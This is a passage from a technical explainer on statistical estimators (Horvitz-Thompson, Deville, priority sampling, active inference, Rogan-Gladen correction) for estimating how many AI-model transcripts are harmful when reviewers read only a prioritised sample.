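The approximation is just as far off for the original design, which isn't conditional Poisson sampling. The error comes from the size of the log. Hájek's formula gives C and D zero probability of being read together, which would make the Yates-Grundy estimator divide by zero. A common correction multiplies the variance by N/(N − 1), which raises it to 3.58, or 6% too high.

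The design that favours A with C has a different problem. Both versions of the formula assume that the software doesn't favour particular combinations, so neither comes close to the true variance of 4.50, and a larger log wouldn't fix that.

### The Deville and Brewer formulas

Hájek's variance still includes the labels of unread transcripts, so an analyst has to estimate it from the sample. Jean-Claude Deville, a French survey statistician, proposed a simple way to do this in 1993:

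v_Dev = [n/(n − 1)]·Σ (1 − π_i)(y_i/π_i − a)²,

where the sum covers reviewed transcripts and a is the average of their ratios y_i/π_i, weighted by 1 − π_i. It takes one pass through the 2,000 labels. It can't be negative, and for equal inclusion probabilities it reduces to the usual formula for a simple random sample.

Ken Brewer, an Australian statistician, developed a second family of formulas from an approximation for a different selection rule. They compare each ratio with the plain average of the ratios, which equals the estimated total divided by n, and differ in how they adjust for large inclusion probabilities. One of them has the same multipliers as Deville's formula and differs only in using the plain average instead of his weighted average. Deville's estimate is never larger than the estimate from that formula, because his weighted average minimizes the sum of squares.

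Neither family suits a very small sample. Over all possible selections from the four-transcript log, Deville's variance estimate averages 1.76, about half the true value.

When a team reads all of its most suspicious transcripts, those transcripts have an inclusion probability of 1 and contribute no variance. Henderson warns that leaving them in these formulas can still distort the result, because they affect n and the averages. The analyst should remove them, estimate the variance for the rest with a correspondingly smaller n, and add the harmful cases among the removed transcripts to the estimated total as a known number.

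### How the approximations perform

Matei and Tillé (2005), in *Evaluation of Variance Approximations and Estimators in Maximum Entropy Sampling*, compared seven approximations to the variance and twenty ways of estimating it from a sample under maximum entropy sampling, also called conditional Poisson sampling. They drew 10,000 samples of each size (10, 20 and 40) from each of three populations. One was a set of 281 Swedish municipalities, used to estimate total tax revenue, in which larger municipalities were more likely to be selected. The other two were artificial, with 100 units each.

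The table gives the percentage of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true total in the first two populations, for samples of 10, 20 and 40.

| Variance estimator | Municipalities | First artificial population |
|---|---|---|
| Horvitz-Thompson | 72.7, 68.8, 71.9 | 93.7, 93.1, 89.8 |
| Yates-Grundy | 95.2, 95.2, 94.8 | 94.8, 94.9, 95.3 |
| Deville | 95.2, 95.3, 94.8 | 94.8, 94.9, 95.2 |
| With-replacement formula | 94.9, 96.1, 98.0 | 95.1, 97.1, 99.3 |

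Deville's formula uses no joint probabilities, yet it did as well as Yates-Grundy. The Horvitz-Thompson variance estimator did badly on the municipalities, where it was negative in about a quarter of samples. This is probably because tax revenue is almost proportional to population, which is when this estimator is weakest. In the third population, where the two variables were poorly matched, it did about as well as the others.

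However, coverage in the simulation was only 35% to 40% for every estimator. The units least likely to be sampled had the largest values, so a few rare selections dominated the estimate. Removing twelve outliers raised coverage to between 72% and 83%. Harmful transcripts that the classifier misses create a similar pattern, since each one has a small chance of review and a large weight. Exact joint probabilities didn't help in the simulation, and there is no reason to expect them to help with transcripts.

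Matei and Tillé's results on bias are less reliable. They measured bias as a percentage of each estimator's own standard deviation. For the municipalities, the bias of Deville's formula stayed within 1%, but that of Brewer's formulas reached about 12% to 13% in samples of 40. Henderson found that the values they used for the true variances were wrong, and she called the results largely misleading. The value for samples of 40 was 29% too high, and she could not find out why. For the smaller samples, she traced the error to the use of target probabilities as coin probabilities, the same mistake that turns 0.8 into 0.90 in the four-transcript log. The coverage figures don't depend on those variances, because they come from checking each interval against the known total.

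Henderson then drew 50,000 samples of each size and this time measured bias against the true variance. For the municipalities, the bias was within 0.2% for Deville's formula and within 2% for Brewer's formulas. She also found that 10,000 samples were too few to rank the estimators reliably, because the estimator that appeared best changed between batches.

With exact joint probabilities, the Yates-Grundy estimator avoided serious errors more consistently than any of the nine approximate formulas she tested. But its mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation, was consistently higher. For the municipalities, it was 1% to 4% higher than with Deville's formula. She doubted that the added consistency justified using exact joint probabilities routinely.

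More recent work supports Deville's formula for larger samples. Skalnes and Oberst proved that under conditional Poisson sampling it converges to the right variance as the log and the sample grow together, provided that all inclusion probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. In their tests on 14 estimation problems with 100 to 1,000 labels, nominal 90% intervals contained the true value 86% to 90% of the time. The lowest figure came from protein data, on which coverage was 84% with 300 labels and 89% with 1,000. The proof is less reassuring for harm rates, because a developer who can review only 2,000 of a million transcripts has to give most transcripts an inclusion probability very close to 0.

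### Randomised systematic sampling

Statistical offices often use a simpler rule, randomised systematic sampling. The software shuffles the log and lays the transcripts end to end along a line, giving each a length equal to its inclusion probability. The line's total length is n. The software picks a random starting point between 0 and 1, marks that point and then every one-unit step after it, and selects the transcripts on which the marks fall. This always yields n reviews and gives each transcript exactly its planned inclusion probability.

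The joint probabilities depend on the shuffle. For the four-transcript log, averaging over all possible orders gives π_AB = 2/3 and 1/15 for each of the other five pairs. The variance is 3.08, a little below the 3.41 under conditional Poisson sampling.

That calculation is easy for four transcripts but impractical for a large log. *Exact and approximation formulas for second-order inclusion probabilities in randomized systematic sampling* (van Berkel and Vondenhoff, 2026), written by two Statistics Netherlands researchers and published in Statistics Canada's journal, gives a general formula that adds up 2^(N−3) terms for each pair in a log of N transcripts. With 40 transcripts, that is about 137 billion terms per pair. The work shrinks considerably if many transcripts share the same inclusion probability, as they would if the developer sorted them into a few risk levels, but van Berkel and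 Vondenhoff consider even this version unworkable for large populations.

They also derived an approximation to the joint probabilities and tested it on five small populations. For samples of two units from eight, its average error was 0.0004, compared with 0.0039 for Hájek's formula, which he designed for a different rule. But the last step of their method solves a system of N equations, which takes roughly N³ operations, or 10¹⁸ for a million transcripts.

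The extra accuracy made little difference to the variance estimates. Van Berkel and Vondenhoff drew samples of 8 to 13 commodities from 40 in the Dutch producer price index, with 1,000 samples of each size. They compared Deville's formula with the Horvitz-Thompson and Yates-Grundy estimators, each using exact and approximate joint probabilities. All five methods gave average estimates within 5% of the true variance, and none was consistently best. Individual estimates varied far more, with standard deviations of roughly 25% to 60% of the true variance. Van Berkel and Vondenhoff concluded that Deville's formula remains the practical choice for large populations.

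Henderson's simulations suggest a slight preference for Brewer's formulas under this rule. For samples of 40 municipalities, Deville's variance estimate was 1.7% too low on average, while one of Brewer's was almost exactly right. Under conditional Poisson sampling, Deville's was almost exactly right and the same Brewer formula was 1.7% too high. A 1.7% error in the variance changes the width of an interval by less than 1%. Shuffling the list matters much more, because systematic selection from a sorted list can leave many pairs with no chance of being selected together.

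### Random keys and a stored threshold

A review queue can also sort transcripts by a random key. For each transcript, the software draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates the key −log(U)/w_i, where w_i is a positive weight that rises with the risk score. Reviewers then read the n transcripts with the smallest keys. Transcripts with higher risk scores tend to get smaller keys, but any transcript can be selected.

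This is equivalent to picking transcripts one at a time without replacement, with each remaining transcript's chance proportional to its weight. Survey statisticians call this *successive sampling*. Its inclusion probabilities are not proportional to the weights. Suppose A and B have weight 4, C and D have weight 1, and two transcripts are reviewed. Proportional probabilities would be 0.8 for A and B and 0.2 for C and D, but the actual values are about 0.756 and 0.244. If C were harmful, an analyst who used 0.2 would count it as 5 harmful transcripts instead of about 4.1.

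Calculating these probabilities exactly is hard for a large log, but the software can store one extra number that makes it unnecessary. Let τ be the smallest key among the transcripts that reviewers did not read, that is, the (n + 1)th smallest overall. The analyst then uses

q_i = 1 − exp(−w_iτ)

in place of π_i. This is the chance that a fresh key for transcript i would fall below τ.

In the invented month, suppose flagged transcripts have weight 100, unflagged ones have weight 1, and the 2,001st smallest key is 0.00103. Then q_i is about 9.8% for a flagged transcript and 0.103% for an unflagged one. A harmful flagged transcript counts as about 10.2 harmful transcripts, and a harmful unflagged one as about 971.

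The value of q_i changes from one selection to the next because τ does, so it only approximates the true inclusion probability. Dividing by it still gives an estimate that is exactly right on average. Suppose every key except transcript i's is fixed, and t is the nth smallest of the others. Reviewers read transcript i only if its key is below t, and the stored threshold is then t. The chance of this is 1 − exp(−w_i t), which is the number the analyst divides by. The average contribution of transcript i is therefore y_i, whatever the other keys are.

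A similar argument removes the joint probabilities. It comes from work on *priority sampling*, a method for summarising large data streams. In *Sampling to estimate arbitrary subset sums*, Duffield, Lund and Thorup used slightly different keys, equivalent to U/w_i, for which q_i is the smaller of w_iτ and 1. They showed that the contributions of any two items have zero covariance, even though the sample size is fixed.

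For two transcripts i and j, fix all the other keys and let t be the (n − 1)th smallest of them. Reviewers read both i and j exactly when both keys are below t, and the stored threshold is then t. Since the two keys are independent, the probability of this is the product of the two values of q. The analyst divides by the same product, so the product of the two contributions has average y_iy_j. This equals the product of their separate averages, so their covariance is zero. The argument needs at least two reviews and works for both kinds of key.

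As a result,

v = Σ y_i²(1 − q_i)/q_i²,

summed over reviewed transcripts, is an unbiased estimate of the variance and is never negative. It looks just like the formula for Poisson sampling. Normally, using that formula for a fixed number of reviews would mean wrongly assuming independence. Here it is correct because the threshold moves with the selection and cancels the dependence.

The method gives up some precision in return. With a fixed number of reviews and equal known probabilities, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the number of transcripts in the log is always exactly N, but threshold-based weights make even that estimate vary. The loss of precision is large if most labels are 1 and negligible if nearly all are 0, as with harm. Priority sampling also does well when the weights match the quantity of interest. *Simple Analysis of Priority Sampling* (2023) cites a paper whose title describes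 it as "essentially optimal".

For a developer, the main requirement is that the software save the threshold and the weights as they were at selection. If reviewers stop early, after 1,700 transcripts in key order, the threshold becomes the 1,701st key. This is valid if they ran out of time, but not if they stopped because of what they had found.

### When the with-replacement formula is safe

The simplest substitute of all treats the sample as if the software had put each transcript back after drawing it. The variance estimate is then

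v_WR = [n/(n − 1)]·Σ (y_i/π_i − estimated T/n)²,

which is Deville's formula without the factor 1 − π_i and with a plain average. Rosén (1991), in *Variance estimation for systematic pps-sampling*, describes this as the most widely used approach for systematic samples at the time. He judged that it works well while the sample is a negligible fraction of the population and gets cruder as the fraction grows. Statistics Sweden's Labour Force Barometer, which prompted his work, often sampled half or more of a population. For such cases he proposed a formula derived from successive sampling, and in Henderson's tests on the municipalities it performed much like Deville's.

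The with-replacement variance is conservative. It is never below Hájek's variance, because it weights each transcript's squared deviation by π_i rather than the smaller π_i(1 − π_i). When every transcript has the same chance of review and half the log is reviewed, it is about twice the true variance, which makes the interval about 41% too wide. In Matei and Tillé's first artificial population, the with-replacement variance was 15% too high for samples of 10 out of 100 and more than twice the true value for samples of 40.

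In a prioritised review, whether the formula is safe to use depends on the inclusion probabilities of the transcripts that produce most of the variance, more than on the share of the log that reviewers read. A team might read 90% of its flagged transcripts and still use the formula safely if nearly all the uncertainty comes from unflagged ones. If it comes mainly from the flagged ones, the formula could overstate the variance about tenfold.

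In the invented month, the choice of formula barely matters. With selection chances of 10% and about 0.1%, Hájek's formula gives a variance of about 200,100 for the estimated total. Treating the selections as independent gives 200,300, and the with-replacement formula gives 200,800. The standard error is 447 or 448 transcripts in each case. Harm is so rare that the estimated total depends very little on how many transcripts reviewers read, so fixing that number removes almost none of the variance.

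This holds only if the software doesn't tend to select harmful transcripts together. In the four-transcript design that favours selecting A and C together, the with-replacement variance is 4.25, below the true value of 4.50. A rule that selects several transcripts from the same user could have a much larger effect.

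## The randomised-priority view: let the risk score set the odds of review

The first two views start from a given selection rule and require a variance formula to suit it. Engineers who measure harmful content every day tend instead to choose a selection rule that makes the interval easy to calculate. The risk score then affects only an item's odds of review.

Pinterest's system is a detailed public example. Dobi and colleagues have run it daily for more than a year. It typically draws 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy, and a language model labels them. The items are images and videos, but most of the arithmetic also applies to model transcripts.

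### Weights and independent draws

The system gives item j the weight

w_j = C_j^ν · (s_j^γ + ε),

where C_j is the number of times people viewed the item, s_j is its risk score and ε is a small positive floor. The exponents ν and γ control how much views and risk matter. If both are zero, every item has the same weight. If ν = 1 and γ = 0, only views count. Pinterest sets both to 1. The draw probability p_j is again the item's share of the total weight.

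Suppose the software makes m draws, putting each item back before the next. The Hansen-Hurwitz ratio estimator of the share of views that went to violating items is

θ̂ = (Σ C_jY_j/p_j) / (Σ C_j/p_j),

where both sums run over the draws and an item that comes up twice counts twice. Divided by m, the top estimates the number of violating views, and the bottom estimates the number of all views. Each is right on average. Their ratio has a small bias that shrinks as m grows.

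With ν = 1, the views cancel out of C_j/p_j, which becomes proportional to 1/(s_j + ε). A violating item with a score of 0.08 therefore counts about ten times as much as one with a score of 0.8, regardless of how many people saw each.

The variance of a ratio has no simple exact formula, so Dobi and colleagues use a straight-line approximation, or *linearisation*. For each draw, let z_j = (C_jY_j − θ̂C_j)/p_j, and let X̂ be the average of C_j/p_j over the draws. Then

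v = Σ z_j² / [m(m − 1)X̂²],

and the 95% interval is θ̂ ± 1.96·√v. No joint probabilities appear, because the draws really are independent. (In production the software can also select without replacement, using random keys, and the formulas are then close approximations.)

The calculation is even simpler for private chats. Each transcript usually has one reader, so C_j = 1, and the developer knows N, so the denominator doesn't have to be estimated. The estimated number of harmful transcripts is the simple average of y_j/p_j over the draws, with the usual standard error for an average.

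A single sample can also give separate rates for different segments. Pinterest stores each sampled item's views by country, part of the app and content age, then estimates a rate for each. A developer could do the same for languages or model versions, although a segment with few harmful transcripts would get a wide interval.

Neither version of the formula gives a usable confidence interval when the sample contains no harmful items, because the estimate and its variance are then both zero. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) reports many days with such samples at Facebook, for policies violated by between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 items.

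### How steeply the odds should rise with risk

In production at Pinterest, weighting draws by risk score and views, rather than by views alone, raised the share of violating items in the samples 6.0-fold, 11.4-fold and 10.8-fold in three policy areas. Dobi and colleagues keep the absolute rates confidential, so they use a simulation to show the effect on interval width. It runs 500 trials of 10,000 draws each from 300,000 artificial items, 0.5% of which violate the policy.

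Raising the score exponent γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, as the share of positives in the sample rose from 0.5% to 1.9%. An exponent of 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%. But at an exponent of 4, the interval was 2.9 times wider than at 1, even though 20% of the sample was positive. A few violating items with low scores had very large weights and dominated the estimate.

Pinterest monitors this on its dashboards with the *effective sample size* proposed by the survey statistician Leslie Kish, (Σa_j)²/Σa_j², where a_j is the weight of draw j in the estimate (here C_j/p_j). The effective sample size equals the number of draws, m, when the weights are equal, and is much smaller when they are very unequal. It fell to 8% of m at an exponent of 2 and to about 1% at an exponent of 4.

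Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, instead use the same term for the number of uniformly random labels that would give the same variance. The two quantities can differ greatly, as the invented month shows. The table assumes 2,000 draws with replacement. Every unflagged transcript has weight 1, and the first column gives the weight of a flagged one.

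| Flagged weight | Harmful transcripts found, on average | Standard error (percentage points) | Kish's effective sample size | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.059 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 16 | 14 | 0.036 | 1,756 | 5,301 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.045 | 1,015 | 3,457 |
| 250 | 72 | 0.059 | 579 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 0.104 | 184 | 640 |

With a weight of 250, reviewers find about fifty times as many harmful transcripts as with a uniform draw, but the interval is no narrower. Flagged transcripts are 250 times as likely to be harmful (5% against 0.02%), so this weight makes the chance of drawing a transcript exactly proportional to its chance of harm, h_i. Let T be the total number of harmful transcripts, so that p_i = h_i/T. A harmful transcript adds 1/(m·p_i) to the variance, so transcript i contributes h_i × T/(m·h_i) = T/m on average, and the whole log contributes NT/m.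 Uniform draws, with p_i = 1/N, contribute the same amount, Σh_i × N/m = NT/m.

The best draw probabilities are proportional to the square root of the chance of harm. The square root of 250 is about 16, and a weight of 16 gives the lowest standard error in the table. But reviewers find less than a third as many harmful transcripts with that weight as with a weight of 100, so a team that wants to catch harm as well as measure it faces a trade-off. Under every weight in the table, a typical review finds no harmful unflagged transcripts, which will matter for coverage.

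The exponents in Pinterest's simulation cannot be copied directly to another classifier, because the simulation's artificial scores are much flatter than true probabilities. Under the distributions that Dobi and colleagues specify, the odds that an item violates the policy rise with the 4.5th power of s/(1 − s), so an exponent of 1 or 2 still made only mild use of the score. A developer whose classifier outputs well-calibrated probabilities would want an exponent of about one half.

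Kish's effective sample size would be a poor guide to the choice, because it doesn't account for how the weights relate to the labels. It falls steadily down the table, while the precision first improves and then worsens. Pinterest's rule of thumb for planning puts it into the usual formula for a random sample. For a flagged weight of 100, this gives a standard error of 0.083 percentage points, nearly double the correct figure. Dobi and colleagues describe the rule as back-of-the-envelope, and they advise choosing the smallest exponent that yields enough positives, with some effective sample size to spare.

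### When the score gets worse

Classifiers age as users and content change. Dobi and colleagues tested this by making the artificial scores less informative while leaving the labels alone.

| Score quality | Bias relative to the true rate | Interval width | Kish's effective sample size, per draw | Positives in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.2% | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.9% |
| Moderately degraded | 0.0% | 1.27 | 0.43 | 1.2% |
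| Severely degraded | +0.2% | 1.63 | 0.49 | 0.8% |

The estimate stayed right on average and the interval widened, as the theory predicts for any score that the software records before drawing transcripts. Kish's measure improved slightly even as the interval widened, which is why Pinterest also tracks the number of positives.

The same property lets developers check the measurement pipeline. When Pinterest replaces its classifier, it runs the measurement with both the old and the new scores and confirms that the two estimates agree within their uncertainty. A clear disagreement would suggest a fault, such as weights that do not match those the software used to draw the sample.

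### Adding predictions to the estimate

Pinterest uses the risk score only to choose items. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, also use a model's predictions in the estimate itself. Let f_i be the model's prediction for transcript i, such as its probability of harm. The difference estimator of the harm rate is

(1/N) · [Σ f_i + Σ (y_i − f_i)/π_i].

The first sum covers the whole log, since predictions take little compute. The second covers only reviewed transcripts and corrects the predictions. It applies the Horvitz-Thompson estimator to the prediction errors y_i − f_i instead of the labels. The correction is therefore right on average however bad the predictions are, as long as the developer finalises them before the review. Skalnes and Oberst trace this approach to survey statisticians working in 1976.

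Zrnic and Candès select transcripts by Poisson sampling, with a separate coin flip for each. On the design-based view, the variance is then

(1/N²) · Σ (y_i − f_i)²(1 − π_i)/π_i,

and the analyst can estimate it by dividing each reviewed transcript's term by π_i once more. (Zrnic and Candès aim at the wider population's rate, which adds a term for the variation between one log and another.) For a given average number of reviews, the variance is lowest when π_i is proportional to the typical size of the model's error on transcripts like i. Reviewers then concentrate on cases where the model is likely to be wrong, which are not always the ones with the highest scores. A transcript that a reliable classifier rates 99% likely to be harmful needs little checking.

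This approach can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Zrnic and Candès estimated how many Americans approved of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messaging after the 2020 election, using survey data and a model that predicted each person's answer from their background. To match the precision of a plain random sample, their method needed over 85% fewer answers for Biden and over 70% fewer for Trump. Most of that reduction came from the predictions, since their method needed only about 25% fewer answers than one that used the same predictions but chose people uniformly.

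Predictions help much less when harm is rare. In the invented month, suppose the model correctly predicts a 5% chance of harm for each flagged transcript and 0.02% for each unflagged one. A harmful unflagged transcript then has a prediction error of 0.9998 instead of a label of 1, so it adds almost exactly as much variance as it would without predictions. With the weights of 100 and 1, the predictions lower the standard error by less than 0.1%. They would help more if they were close to 1 for harmful transcripts that the flag misses, but a developer with such a model would probably have used it for flagging.

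The usual rule for choosing the probabilities also needs care. For yes-or-no labels, Zrnic and Candès make π_i proportional to the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the model's probability of a positive label. When nearly every p is close to zero, this means selecting transcripts roughly in proportion to p. In the invented month, flagged transcripts would then be 250 times as likely to be reviewed as unflagged ones, which is no better than choosing at random.

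### Guarding against a bad score

Low selection probabilities are dangerous when the model is confidently wrong, because a harmful transcript it rated safe gets a huge weight if selected. Zrnic and Candès therefore set each transcript's probability to a weighted average of the model's rule and a uniform rule. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives the uniform rule a 30% share, which keeps every probability above 30% of its uniform value.

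Mixing two rules can also give a smaller standard error than either rule alone. In the invented month, the uniform rule and the 250-to-1 rule each have a standard error of 0.059 percentage points, while an equal mix of the two has one of 0.040.

Li and colleagues use data to choose the mix of the model's rule and the uniform one. They define a path of rules from the first to the second, all with the same expected number of reviews, and pick the rule with the lowest estimated variance. Their recommended path takes a weighted geometric average of the two rules' review probabilities and rescales it. Halfway along, a transcript's chance of review is proportional to the square root of its probability under the model's rule, so in the invented month this halfway rule gives flagged transcripts about 16 times the chance of unflagged ones and reaches the minimum of 0.036.

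Picking the right point on the path requires an estimate of how wrong the model is on each kind of transcript. Li and colleagues make this estimate from an initial batch of labels, which counts towards the budget. Because the estimate may be poor, they choose the point that does best in the worst case over all error patterns within some distance of the estimate. They prove that the result is at least as precise as either end of the path in large samples, if the error estimates converge to the truth.

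Their tests included estimating the share of news headlines that contain misinformation. The language model GPT-4o labelled the headlines and stated its confidence in each label, and people were more likely to check low-confidence labels. GPT-4o was often overconfident, so some of its mistakes were very unlikely to be checked, and the plain method often gave wide intervals. The robust version was essentially never worse than uniform selection.

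This approach would be hard to use at a harm rate of 0.07%. An initial random batch of 200 transcripts would contain a harmful one only about 13% of the time, so a developer would learn almost nothing from it about which harmful transcripts the classifier misses. Labels from earlier months would be more useful, if the classifier has not changed much.

Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, also find the original method brittle when the scores are noisy. They fit a smooth curve instead of using a mix. The curve converts uncertainty scores into selection probabilities and minimises the estimated variance of the quantity of interest. In a test on chest X-rays that compared rates of enlarged hearts above and below age 40, the method was about as precise as a random sample nearly three times as large. Their method also needs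 enough labels to learn where the model errs, and the number of reviews meets the budget only on average.

### Fixing the number of reviews

Poisson sampling leaves the number of reviews to chance, which adds variance because each extra review can shift the estimate. Skalnes and Oberst propose conditional Poisson sampling as a replacement, with the same inclusion probabilities but exactly n reviews. In large samples, the variance of the estimated number of harmful transcripts falls by

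[Σ (y_i − f_i)(1 − π_i)]² / Σ π_i(1 − π_i),

with both sums over the whole log. This is the part of the variance that the number of reviews explains, by the same reasoning as in Hájek's formula. It can't be negative, so fixing the number never hurts in large samples. It is zero if the prediction errors cancel out, after weighting by each transcript's chance of not being reviewed. If the model predicts too little harm, the errors are mostly positive and each extra review tends to push the estimate up. If it predicts too much, each extra review tends to push the estimate down.

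Fixing the number of reviews barely reduces the standard error in the invented month without predictions, but it helps much more when the model is badly biased. Suppose the model predicts a 1% chance of harm for every unflagged transcript instead of 0.02%. With weights of 100 and 1, Poisson sampling then has a standard error of 0.054 percentage points, and fixing the number of reviews lowers it to 0.050. Leaving the predictions out of the estimate gives 0.045, so it is better to correct the model or drop it.

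Skalnes and Oberst ran their comparisons 5,000 times at each of five budgets, from 100 to 1,000 labels. On artificial data with equal selection chances, fixing the number of reviews made no difference when the prediction errors averaged zero, but it cut the estimate's typical error by 30% when every prediction was too high by the same amount. With the original models and data from Zrnic and Candès, the two designs were within 2% of each other.

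A more realistic test trained a model to predict incomes in California, then used its predictions to guide surveys of four other states. The model's average prediction was too high by 29% in Alabama, 23% in Oregon, 14% in Texas and 8% in Massachusetts. Fixing the sample size lowered the error by 3% in Alabama and 4% in Oregon, but made no significant difference in Texas or Massachusetts. Compared with a simple random sample, the fixed-size design lowered the error by 15% in all four states.

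The exception came from the election survey. Skalnes and Oberst raised the model's predictions without changing how it ranked people, and used the raised predictions both to choose people and to estimate approval. The model now predicted 65% approval for Trump, when the true figure was 30%. The fixed-size design still beat Poisson sampling by 13%, but its error was 86% larger than that of a simple random sample.

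This happened because the shift raised the predictions. A person whom the original model rated 50% likely to approve now had a prediction of about 95%, so the selection rule treated the answer as nearly certain and rarely chose that person. Someone rated 5% likely to approve now had a prediction of about 51% and became roughly ten times as likely to be asked. As a result, the survey mostly asked people whose answers were easy to predict and gave huge weights to the few others it asked.

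Skalnes and Oberst recommend a simple random sample, or a different model for setting the odds of review, when the predictions are very biased. The model that sets the odds can differ from the one whose predictions enter the estimate. A rough score that identifies where errors are likely may be enough to set the odds, even if it is useless as a prediction in the estimate.

### When the labels are wrong

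None of these intervals accounts for a language model's labelling errors, so Pinterest has to deal with them separately. Let r be the labeller's recall, the share of harmful items that it marks harmful, and let e be its false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it marks harmful. If θ is the true rate, the labeller's rate is on average

θ_L = rθ + e(1 − θ).

The bias relative to the true rate is about e/θ − (1 − r + e). Missed harm can lower the result by at most 100%, but false positives can raise it by far more when harm is rare. In the example from Dobi and colleagues, where the true rate and the false positive rate are both 0.1%, a labeller with perfect recall would report almost double the true rate. With 90% recall, it would report 0.19%, which is 90% too high. Reviewing more transcripts would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't remove this bias.

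Prioritised review makes the problem more visible. With weights of 100 and 1 in the invented month, about 995 of the 2,000 draws are unflagged. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the labeller wrongly marks about one of them as harmful. That mistake adds 995 to the estimated number of harmful transcripts, when the true number is 698. As well as biasing the estimate, false positives among unflagged transcripts would raise the standard error from 0.045 to about 0.11 percentage points.

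If the developer knows r and e, the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which comes from medical screening, removes the bias:

θ = (θ_L − e)/(r − e).

In the 90% recall example, this gives (0.1899% − 0.1%)/0.899 = 0.1%, as it should. The hard part is estimating e accurately enough. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[Var(θ_L) + θ²·Var(r) + (1 − θ)²·Var(e)] / (r − e)²,

where each variance refers to an estimate. For rare harm, θ² is tiny, so uncertainty about recall hardly matters, while uncertainty about e enters almost in full. Suppose people check the labeller on 2,000 randomly chosen harmless transcripts and the true false positive rate is 0.1%. The estimate of e then has a standard error of 0.07 percentage points, which is as large as the month's harm rate. Getting it down to 0.02 would take about 25,000 checks. The corrected rate can also come out negative, whenever the labeller's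 rate is below the estimate of e.

The checks must also use the same random design and weights as the main sample. Labellers often find high-risk content harder, so their error rates differ between flagged and unflagged transcripts. Suppose the false positive rate is 1% for flagged transcripts and 0.05% for unflagged ones. The overall rate across the harmless transcripts in the invented month is 0.059%. But about half of the reviewed transcripts are flagged, so a plain average over them gives roughly 0.5%, nearly nine times too high. With 90% recall, the labeller would mark about 0.12% of all transcripts as harmful, and subtracting 0.5% from that would give a negative harm rate. Dividing each check by its transcript's selection probability recovers the 0.059%.

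Pinterest sends a random part of each sample to human reviewers for this purpose. It doesn't apply the correction routinely, because the correction adds noise. As a rule of thumb, the team applies it when the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. When the measured rate jumps, experts re-check the positive items that influenced it most before accepting the change.

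Re-checking labels only after the rate jumps up would leave false positives in on all other days. A smaller review can avoid this by having a person re-read every transcript labelled positive, whichever way the rate has moved. In the invented month, that would be about 50 to 60 transcripts. This would remove most false positives and leave mainly the bias from missed harm, which with 90% recall would make the estimate about 10% too low.

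## The sequential view: use the probabilities that held at each step

The methods described so far require the developer to fix every transcript's chance of selection before the review begins. In an adaptive review, those chances depend on what reviewers have already found.

In the sequential view, a team reviewing adaptively should record the probabilities that the software used at each step and build the estimate from those, rather than try to work out each transcript's overall inclusion probability.

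### Why the inclusion probability is out of reach

In an adaptive review, a transcript's inclusion probability is an average over every path the review might have taken, and some of those paths depend on labels nobody has seen. For example, suppose reviewers read two transcripts from a log of four, E, F, G and H, where E and F come from the same user. The software picks the first transcript with equal probability from all four. If that transcript is harmful and its user has another one in the log, the software picks the user's other transcript next with probability 0.8 and each of the remaining two with probability 0.1. Otherwise, it picks each of the three remaining transcripts with equal probability.

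Suppose reviewers read G, which is harmless, and then F. To use the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, the analyst needs π_F, the probability that F is read at all. The software could have picked F first (probability 0.25), after G (0.083), after H (0.083) or after E. The last probability is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 if E is harmful and 0.083 if it isn't. So π_F is either 0.617 or 0.5, and the analyst can't tell which because nobody has read E.

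A real log has far more paths, and simulating them would require the labels of all the unread transcripts.

### Li and Kanoulas's review loop

*When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Li and Kanoulas, 2020) comes closest to applying the Horvitz-Thompson estimator to a review of this kind. Technology-assisted review searches a large collection for relevant documents, such as emails for a lawsuit or studies for a medical review. Reviewers read the documents that a model ranks highest, the model retrains on their labels, and the cycle repeats. This finds relevant documents quickly but doesn't show how many are left to find.

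Li and Kanoulas selected documents by random draw instead of taking the top of the ranking. In each round, the software trains a model on the labels so far and ranks the whole collection, including documents that reviewers have already read. It gives the document at rank r a draw probability proportional to log(N/r), then draws a batch with replacement. Reviewers label any new documents in the batch, and the next batch is about 10% larger. After each round, the software estimates the total number of relevant documents and checks whether reviewers have found enough of them.

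The logarithm favours highly ranked documents only mildly. In the invented month, the top-ranked transcript would have about 14 times the average chance on each draw, and the top 1% of transcripts would get less than 6% of the draws.

Let p_i(t) be document i's draw probability in round t, and n_t the number of draws in that round. Li and Kanoulas calculate the inclusion probability as

π_i = 1 − Π_t (1 − p_i(t))^n_t,

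where Π_t multiplies over the rounds. The product is meant to be the chance that every draw misses document i. For two documents, they use

π_ij = π_i + π_j − [1 − Π_t (1 − p_i(t) − p_j(t))^n_t].

The bracketed part is meant to be the chance of drawing at least one of the two. Both formulas would be correct if the developer had fixed all the draw probabilities in advance.

Li and Kanoulas then offer two estimators. The Horvitz-Thompson version uses these values of π_i and counts each document once. The Hansen-Hurwitz version averages y_i/p_i(t) over all the draws, where p_i(t) is the probability that held when the software made each draw. Li and Kanoulas give a variance estimate for each, but warn that neither variance estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased.

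### How the method performed

They tested the method on three sets of medical reviews, with 30 or 31 topics each, and on two email collections. One held 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida, with 34 topics, and the other held 685,592 emails from the energy company Enron, with two topics. The user sets a target for the share of relevant documents to find. The table shows the share of relevant documents reviewers had found when the method stopped and, in brackets, the share of the collection they had read.

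| Collection | Relevant documents | Target 100% | Target 90% | Target 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical reviews, 2017 | 1.80% | 99.9% (63%) | 88.4% (42%) | 78.7% (34%) |
| Medical reviews, 2018 | 2.05% | 99.2% (66%) | 89.2% (44%) | 78.1% (35%) |
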